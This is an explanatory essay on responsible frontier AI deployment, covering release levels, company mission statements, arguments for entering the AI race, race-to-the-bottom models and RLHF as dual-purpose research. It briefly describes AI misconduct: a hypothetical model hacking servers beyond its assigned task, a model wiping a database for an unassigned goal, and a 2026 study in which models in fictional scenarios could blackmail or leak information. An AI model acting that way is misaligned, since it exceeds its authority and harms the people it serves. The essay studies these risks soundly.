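# Responsible deployment of frontier AI: building powerful systems while helping society adapt to them

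## What the goal of responsible deployment contains

Responsible deployment of frontier AI means building the most capable AI systems while making sure that their arrival goes well for society. Several leading AI companies say this is their goal. Suppose one of these companies builds a model that finds software flaws better than most human experts. A bank could use the model to repair its systems, but a criminal could use it to break into them. The company must decide who may use the model, how soon, and under what restrictions.

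The case is barely hypothetical. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026) described a wave of disclosures of serious vulnerabilities that frontier AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Some people were calling it "Black October". Ball is Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI but was giving his own views. He calls finding such flaws a dual-use capability, one that serves both defence and attack. He expects other such capabilities to follow, each with its own scramble to use it for good before malicious actors use it for harm.

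### Three claims inside one goal

A company that says it deploys frontier AI responsibly is claiming three things about itself:

- The building claim: it develops models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.
- The release claim: it puts a model to use only where the benefits justify the harms.
- The adaptation claim: its releases help society adjust to what AI can do.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company can build at the frontier and sell every model on the day training ends, without weighing the decision. It can also withhold the model, so that outsiders aren't harmed by it but also do nothing to prepare for the next one.

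The release claim holds for many firms far from the frontier, since a maker of small translation models can weigh benefit against harm as carefully as anyone. It can also hold when society fails to adapt. If the flaw-finding model goes only to one defence contractor under a confidentiality agreement, it may do much good there and very little harm, but hospitals and water companies will be no better prepared than before.

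Releasing a system without care can still help society adapt. If the company gave the flaw-finder to everybody tomorrow, software makers would soon learn how exposed they were and might well adapt faster than under any cautious plan. But the harm from break-ins along the way might still outweigh the benefit of adapting faster. A company can also help society adapt without being at the frontier. For example, a company two years behind could release good tools for repairing old code.

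The claims also require different evidence. Anyone can check the building claim against public tests of capability. The release claim depends on a judgement that the company makes mostly in private. The adaptation claim depends on a comparison with a world in which the company held back, which nobody can observe.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company's true mission is for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) to go well for humanity, whoever builds it. The letter's signatories infer that any wish to build AGI must stay subordinate to that purpose. The inference seems right as far as it goes. If building at the frontier made a good outcome less likely, the mission Brockman describes would count against building,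 so the decision to build needs a separate justification.

### Capability, safeguards and two sources of harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its maker is a frontier developer. A model can fall behind the frontier without changing, as more capable models are released. A capability is anything a model can do when someone prompts or equips it well enough, including things its developer never intended and has not yet noticed.

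Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it. These include software that detects misuse, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves.

Which safeguards help depends on where the harm comes from. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, such as a hacker asking the flaw-finding model for a way into a hospital's network. Misalignment is when the model acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. For example, the flaw-finding model might be told to test one company's servers and break into another company's in the process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of misuse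 depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He writes that the risk of losing control of a misaligned model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

The line between the two is less clear in practice. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, used to list three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. A later version separated manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers, and put everything that goes wrong on the model's side under one heading. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would have kept misaligned goals separate from execution errors. The distinction is useful because a model that wipes a database by mistake needs different repairs from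 one that wipes it in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it.

### The steps of release

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it comes in degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) described six, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
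| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | A little more at each stage | The timing of the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's own site or app | The model, the interface and user accounts | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a channel through which other software sends requests) | Build on the model, and sometimes adapt it | Monitoring of users, limits on the rate of use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
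| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model themselves | Very little | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

Developers choosing a point on this scale trade control against scrutiny. A more open release lets outsiders audit and study a model, but the developer loses the means to stop abuse, because anyone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards. Developers keep firm control with a more closed release, but power then concentrates in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems, which Solaiman treats as a real drawback of caution. She also found that since GPT-2, developers had more often closed or limited access to language models, especially the larger models of large companies.

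A developer can gate most of these levels by choosing its users one by one. This works tolerably well for hosted models, because the developer can revoke access, but badly for downloads, because researchers pass files to one another. Staged release has a similar weakness, because it depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer chooses to release them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but someone leaked them within 12 days.

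Two entries on the scale fit awkwardly. Staged release is a schedule, while the other five entries are kinds of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and by the end people could download it. "Fully closed" covers both a model that nobody uses and one that its developer uses heavily every day, and the difference between the two has grown as models have become more capable. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and Pachocki (2026) name an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and think that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. A model in that role is in heavy use before any customer has seen it. Outsiders cannot misuse it at that stage unless they steal it, but misalignment can do damage from the first day of use.

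A coarser division suits the decisions companies now face. Internal deployment is use inside the company, limited deployment is use by chosen partners, and general deployment is use by all customers. Open-weight release goes further by letting anyone download the model's trained parameters. If the developer discovers a problem, it can withdraw a hosted model the same day, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

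### The goal in the companies' own words

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes all three claims, but gives them unequal weight. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. It still insists on building, because it believes it must be at the cutting edge to address AGI's effects on society and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". On release, it commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The Charter gives the least weight to adaptation, promising public goods, mostly published research, to help society on the path to AGI.

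In the Charter's best-known clause, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Few companies have promised in writing to help a competitor win, but the promise is loose, because OpenAI itself decides whether the rival is value-aligned and estimates its odds, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause again as part of OpenAI's effort to align its incentives with a good outcome.

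*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It develops the release claim more fully than the Charter does. Altman accepts a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm, including catastrophes, local harms and corrosive effects on society. Where the effects are uncertain, OpenAI is to start cautiously and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. The statement develops the adaptation claim much more fully than the Charter. Altman writes that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", and he presents this as an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models and learning from each.

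The new text also drops the promise to stop and assist, the statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity that OpenAI had accepted in 2018. In place of the promise, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This covers more situations than the old clause but commits OpenAI to less, because no specific condition triggers it and nobody has to stop competing. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) describes a de-emphasis on AGI, and a word count supports this, since the abbreviation occurs twelve times in the Charter and twice in the longer 2026 text. In the fifth principle, OpenAI expressly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out,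 but Altman commits to being open about when, how and why the principles change.

The Charter's present standing is unclear. OpenAI left it on its website after April, but said in its June public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found the 2018 definition of AGI still in place in September 2026. That month, according to Axios, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought it had arrived. If he is right, the promise to assist a rival that gets close to AGI first can no longer apply.

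The official mission has become shorter too. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings year by year and found that in 2016 and 2017 the company wanted to help the world "build safe AI technology". Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that by the 2024 filing only one sentence remained, about AGI benefiting all of humanity, and the word "safe" was gone. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it explicitly. OpenAI still writes about safety, and there is more about harm in its principles than there ever was in the Charter, but it now makes fewer commitments that an outsider could hold it to.

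OpenAI keeps this double aim in its latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), where Altman and Brockman give human empowerment and control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", a line that accompanies videos such as *Finding humour in AI*. Only the word "responsibly" covers how the company releases its systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* partly explains what that word means. It acknowledges that AI could do harm unless people develop and deploy it responsibly, and it describes an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer, that evaluates research and projects. The mission statement does not mention helping society adapt to AI, although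 "benefit" could include it.

In his essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's version of this goal as helping the world "realize AI's extraordinary benefits *and* greatly reduce the risk", across the whole industry as well as for its own models. The company argued for this at greater length in an earlier statement, "Core Views on AI Safety".

### Three goals it resembles

A safety-only laboratory wants the same outcome but rejects the claim about building, so it studies, tests or criticises frontier models and leaves others to make them. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce work close to this pattern. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, lists them among the outside organisations that are to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The Charter's remark that advocacy alone would be insufficient is OpenAI's answer to anyone who thinks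 such work is enough. Still, OpenAI evidently finds outside assessors useful, and they need others to build the frontier models they assess.

People who want a halt to development think no company should build at the frontier for now, however careful its releases. Amodei calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. He and advocates of a halt therefore disagree partly about a question of fact, whether AI can be built safely, and partly about who would continue if the careful companies stopped. Amodei does want to pace development so that safeguards can keep up, and Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow it "when needed". Both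 positions are compatible with all three claims.

The goal of releasing everything as quickly as possible keeps the building claim and often the adaptation claim, but drops the weighing. The companies' own language shows its appeal. Altman wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" so that power isn't concentrated in a few companies, which is also the standard argument for open release. Someone who held that view without reservation would release every model. Altman has reservations, but he now calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", and an advocate of fast release can fairly cite this as a case of needless caution. That caution delayed full access by about nine months, but if OpenAI had released the weights at once and the fear had proved sound, it could not have taken them back.

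## The argument for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

Anyone who fears what powerful AI might do could join a safety-only laboratory. Founding a company to build it instead takes an argument that the world is safer with one more builder in it. The fullest statement of that argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Amodei restated it at the start of his November 2026 essay. Neither text sets it out step by step, but it comes to this:

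1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the company does.
2. Researchers need frontier models to do much of the work that would make powerful AI safe.
3. A leading company can improve what other developers do.
4. The company's presence speeds the field up, but the extra speed adds less risk than the company's work removes.
5. The company will hold back when it must.

Conclusion: the total risk from AI is lower if the company exists than if it doesn't.

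Amodei asserts this conclusion in almost these words. He also rejects the assumption that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the odds were fixed, a careful builder could not improve them, and the conclusion would not follow.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a company's safety research removes more risk than the company adds by speeding up AI development. Accepting that claim amounts to accepting the conclusion, and the other premises mainly support it. One such premise is that others will build powerful AI anyway. If they would not, the company would be creating all the risk, and its research could at best remove some of it.

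### Anthropic's case in 2023

Anthropic argued that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this forces a difficult trade-off, because research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

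The value of that trade depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training on human ratings are largely sufficient, and catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of the danger and warn others, so that the world's institutions could stop development.

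The argument for entry is strongest in the intermediate scenario, where good research changes the outcome. In the optimistic scenario, an additional careful company does little harm or good. In the pessimistic scenario, each more capable model brings the disaster closer, and the only benefit is the value of the warning. Anthropic conceded that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic world until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

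That rule is demanding for a company that trains larger and larger models, and it makes the promise to hold back very important. In 2023 Anthropic was still planning to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

The claim that someone will build powerful AI could mean that someone will do so eventually, or that someone will do so about as soon even without the company's help. The argument for entry depends on the second, stronger version, since a company that brings the technology forward by ten years has changed a great deal even if it was coming anyway. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts the weaker version but rejects the stronger. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent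 superintelligence but can delay it, and proposes putting it off until 2040 so that the world is ready.

Anthropic expected powerful AI soon mostly because of trends. In the mid-2010s, the computation used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. In 2023 Anthropic expected the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold over the next five years, and thought there was a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated.

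The forecast may well have been sound, but the trend in computation depends on how much companies choose to spend, and Anthropic is one of those companies. Extending the trend assumes that they all carry on as before, so it can't show what would happen if several of the leading developers stopped.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. In another of her examples, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that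 mould affected bacteria, but by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939.

Her list is good evidence that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Countries that ban human cloning lose very little if another country permits it. But if one developer builds an AI powerful enough to dominate or destroy everyone else, it hardly matters how many others abstained. Restraint over AI therefore has to be more complete than restraint over most of the technologies on her list. Nuclear weapons are the closer comparison, and the record there is mixed, since a few states built them and most did not.

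Grace replies that restraint can be more complete when the danger is plain. Hardly anybody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because eating sand harms the person who does it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill the builder too, good information might provide much of the restraint. David Krueger, an AI researcher, pointed to a more physical means of restraint in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. He said that developers want someone to defuse the race but believe nobody can. He thinks they are mistaken, because nobody can keep up the present pace without huge quantities of chips and the energy to run them.

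Even a failed attempt to stop frontier AI development would delay it somewhat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, guessed in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would reach the same disastrous point perhaps a year later. He meant this as a reason for despair, but Grace, who quotes him, thinks a year is worth having. Safety research continues in the meantime, politics and public opinion can change quickly, and one year of delay may make another possible.

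### "If we don't, someone else will"

If the stronger claim is true, and rivals would build the same AI at about the same time, then a company seems to do no harm by joining in, because its absence would change nothing. This is the replaceability argument. Elon Musk made it bluntly in June 2025 when he explained why he had stopped holding back on AI. He said it was happening whether he took part or not, and "I'd rather be a participant."

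Musk's version excuses taking part but gives no reason to think that taking part makes anything safer. For a safety-minded founder to make AI safer by taking part, it must be true that others would develop the same capabilities without her but would not do the safety work or set a good example. This is possible, since a rival could easily match a company's models and neglect safety research. But the same people usually contribute to both. An excellent engineer who makes the company's safety work possible also makes its models better, so it would be odd if, without her, the world were much less safe but AI advanced just as fast.

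The belief that the race is unavoidable also helps make it so, because each company justifies building frontier AI by saying that the others will build it anyway.

Grace shows with a simple game how much turns on what a rival will do. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. That is an ordinary arms race, and it always pays to build. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything for both players. One player's expected payoffs become:

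| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player abstains | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is now to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is building or abstaining, so mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other.

With Grace's payoffs, which she says are made up, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 45%. If each player would lose 100 units from destruction instead of ten, that threshold falls to about 8%. But building in response to another builder is worthwhile at any chance below 90%, however bad destruction is. This is because of the assumption that a second builder adds no further risk, which favours building.

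So the replaceability argument is fairly strong for a company that cannot influence its rivals' behaviour, but much weaker for one that might. A company that expects to improve other developers' safety practices can hardly claim to have no influence on whether they race.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that it matters whether the good guys or the bad guys build superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers want, and that an AI does not pick up good intentions from "whoever's standing closest". If they are right, a careful developer winning the race would not make the outcome any safer. They assume that present methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, which is Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. Amodei rejects that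 assumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people build frontier AI because someone else would build it anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race* allows that an engineer may think her own choice barely affects the odds, while the salary and status are certainly real. But it puts more weight on optimism and on people getting used to risk. It notes that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, whereas bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. When researchers now say that China would build it first, Yudkowsky and Soares object that OpenAI's founders gave no such reason when they began. This objection casts more doubt on the founders' candour than on the argument, because a reason found later can still be a good one.

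*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that a company which thinks rivals are forcing it to charge ahead should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei has since gone part of the way by proposing legislation to limit the pace of frontier development, but Anthropic keeps building in the meantime.

### What racing does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) drop the assumption that an extra builder adds no risk and calculate how much safety the builders give up. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

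A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, differences in capability decide the race and a team gains little by reducing its precautions. When *μ* is small, a team can get ahead by dropping its precautions.

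Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, because its own AI would bring it *s* on average and the rival's would bring it *s*(1 − *e*). Against this, in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting until gain and cost are equal:

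*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), and doubling the number of teams halves the winner's level of safety.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. When every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

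The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (*μ* = 0.4), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 82% | 89% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 73% | 87% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues add that if skill matters little, more teams "certainly" increase the danger even when teams know only their own capability. "Certainly" is slightly too strong, because under their formula a third team slightly lowers the risk if enmity is below one seventh.

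They also overstate the effect of information when they write in the abstract that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as the other cases, but knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. This happens when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as on the left side of the table.

Frontier developers today know a lot about one another from public tests and from using each other's products, so the bottom row is probably the closest to their situation. In that row an extra team always raises the risk, because it makes a narrow lead more likely. This counts against entry, but less than it seems to. The argument for entry depends on a company being more careful than its rivals, whereas every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same values and responds to the same incentives. A team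 that refused to cut its precautions at all would win only if it was far more capable than the rest.

Enmity is more awkward for the safety-minded founder, who enters the race because she thinks it would be terrible if a rival built powerful AI first. In the model, that belief is a high value of *e*, which makes a team cut its precautions. If she thinks a careless rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, she has a strong motive to become careless herself to prevent it.

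### Weighing entry in numbers

An invented example shows how the two effects of entry compare. Suppose that by speeding up the field, a new company adds *a* = 3 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe. If it builds the decisive system first, its care removes *b* = 10 points, and the chance that it comes first is *q* = 0.3. Its influence on other developers removes another *c* = 1 point whoever wins. Entry lowers the risk if

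*qb* + *c* > *a*

Here the left side is 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4, which is more than 3, so entry lowers the risk by one point. The two sides are equal if the company has a 20% chance of coming first. At 15%, the left side falls to 2.5 and entry raises the risk by half a point.

The four numbers are not independent. A company can raise its chance of coming first by training larger models and hiring more of the best researchers, but this also pushes its rivals to go faster. Suppose it raises *q* from 0.3 to 0.5 but doubles *a* from 3 to 6 as a result. The left side is now also 6, and the whole benefit of entry is gone. Amodei concedes the point in general terms, writing that a leader can pull the rest of the industry upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead to manage this tension, and that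 its record supports the strategy overall, but he does not quantify either effect.

People who disagree about entry often disagree about only one of these numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares set *b* at zero because they think no winner can make superintelligence safe, so entry is harmful unless the company's influence alone outweighs the acceleration. Grace is less absolute but suspects that people commonly overrate the value of having someone who shares their values in charge, though she would still give up a lot to be in the room where decisions are made.

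The inequality also compares entry only with doing nothing, but the founders could have spent the same years on safety research that every developer can use. Entry is a mistake, even if it reduces risk, when the same people could have reduced risk more from outside. Grace built a rough model in which a player divides its effort between safety and speed while its opponent puts everything into speed. Half of the player's safety work also protects the opponent's AI. Putting all its effort into safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero. In the case Grace describes, this is still the best choice, because making the opponent's AI half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety. The result depends heavily on the opponent using the research, and Grace says her models are flawed in many ways.

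Another problem is that would-be founders make these estimates themselves. If ten groups consider entering and each makes an honest but inaccurate guess, the group that enters will tend to be the one whose errors were most in its own favor. And if every group thinks it would be safer than the others, some must be wrong about *b*, which measures how much safer a company is than whoever would have won without it.

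### What is known about acceleration

Nobody has measured *a*, and the evidence about it consists mostly of individual episodes. In the earliest, in 2019, several people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Partly because of those results, the same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Anthropic says the laws provided a justification for the expense. Every other company that could afford the computers could use the same justification, so this work may well have accelerated the field more than any single product release.

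Anthropic was more careful afterwards. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful even about demonstrations. A demonstration can help rivals move faster even if it reveals no methods, because it shows them that something is possible.

Anthropic's best-known case of restraint is its decision not to release the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It did not say that Claude had met a safety standard it had previously failed. Anthropic had waited to avoid advancing the public frontier, so it could stop waiting once other companies had advanced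 it.

Anthropic held back Claude when it could have sold it, which supports the case for entry by giving at least some evidence that a company at the frontier will show restraint. But one company's restraint may achieve little. If Anthropic had released Claude at once, the rush to build chatbots might have started only about half a year earlier.

The response to ChatGPT suggests that a first release can have a much larger effect. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Building a large language model from nothing takes longer than that, so Google must already have had most of the technology, and ChatGPT's success probably made it willing to release that technology sooner. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up its rivals' releases, but its effect on their capabilities is harder to judge.

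How closely developers follow one another affects both the harm and the benefit of a careful company building frontier AI. If the next company is only months behind, a careful company that stays out delays the field by only months, so its entry does little harm. But if it enters and gets ahead, its lead is also only months long, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead leaves the winner very little room for safety.

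## Safety research that also raises capability

People who argue for building frontier AI often claim both that safety researchers need the strongest models to do their work (the access claim) and that this work makes models stronger (the spillover claim).

Whether safety research needs a frontier model is a separate question from whether it raises capability. A researcher who tests whether a frontier model will blackmail people needs that model, but her test doesn't improve it. When OpenAI began training AI on human ratings in 2017, it worked with simulated robots and Atari games, which needed nothing like a frontier model. Companies later used the technique to train commercial chatbots.

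The access claim supports the argument for entering the race. The spillover claim mostly counts against it, because stronger models add to the acceleration that a careful company is supposed to outweigh. But spillover can also help safety methods spread, since rivals will readily copy a method that improves their products and may ignore one that makes them worse. Research that improves both safety and capability is called dual-purpose research.

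### Whether the work needs a frontier model

Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems. A model that cannot plan, for example, cannot carry out a long deception, and a remedy for such deception is hard to test until some model can attempt it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) expects most effective safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to posing a risk. Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, came to this view partly because he had wrongly expected some more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate one another, to give interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3. In the comments under his post, he said he had been off by about two orders of magnitude.

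Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that did better on two tests of knowledge tended to behave worse, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and restraint. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence of the same kind. But correlations from so few models are fragile. Elsewhere in Wang and colleagues' study, a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (−0.64) disappeared when the sample grew to 18 (+0.02). Even if a failure is more common in strong models, it may still be common enough in weak ones to study there.

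Even if researchers need frontier models, they don't have to build them. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour through an ordinary paid account. They need the weights to study its internal workings, and they need earlier versions of the model, which developers rarely share, to study how a failure develops during training. A company could give outsiders all of this, and OpenAI's embedded assessments are a step in that direction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adds that researchers without access to strong AI can still build benchmarks, rule out dead ends and get safety features into systems early. It cites the internet, which is still insecure partly because its first protocols ignored security.

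The claim that safety researchers need access to frontier models is a good argument for letting them into the companies that already build those models. It supports founding another such company only if the existing ones would keep researchers out or impose terms that ruin their work. That could well happen, since outsiders depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining.

### Training on human preferences

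Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main historical case of safety research that changed commercial products. After its initial training, a language model does little more than continue text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, regarded this as a failure of alignment. At OpenAI they trained GPT-3 to do what users ask, in three steps:

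1. People write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The team used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People rank several answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. In the standard form, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so a lead of two points means an 88% chance.
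3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The final training run for the large InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

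Some of the gains were clearly in safety. When InstructGPT had to work from a given text, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. But it was no less biased, and because it was better at following instructions, including bad ones, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when someone asked it for toxic text.

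Whether RLHF raised capability depends on what counts as capability. On several standard language tests, the RLHF models at first did worse than GPT-3. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. If capability includes everything a model can do with skilled prompting, RLHF added little, because it mostly made such prompting unnecessary. But customers pay for what a model does when they simply ask, and by that measure RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did.

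### Whether RLHF hastened the chatbots

Christiano published his defence of RLHF two months after the release of ChatGPT, which used the technique. His main argument is that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. If nobody has built RLHF, hardly anyone will listen to a warning that it fails in some subtle way. More ambitious methods, including debate, use the same technical components.

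Christiano thinks research on RLHF sped up AI only slightly, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to advance capabilities, and because companies would have found RLHF or something like it anyway. He would "wildly guess" that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argues that holding back useful AI leads to faster, more abrupt change later, when people realise what the models can do.

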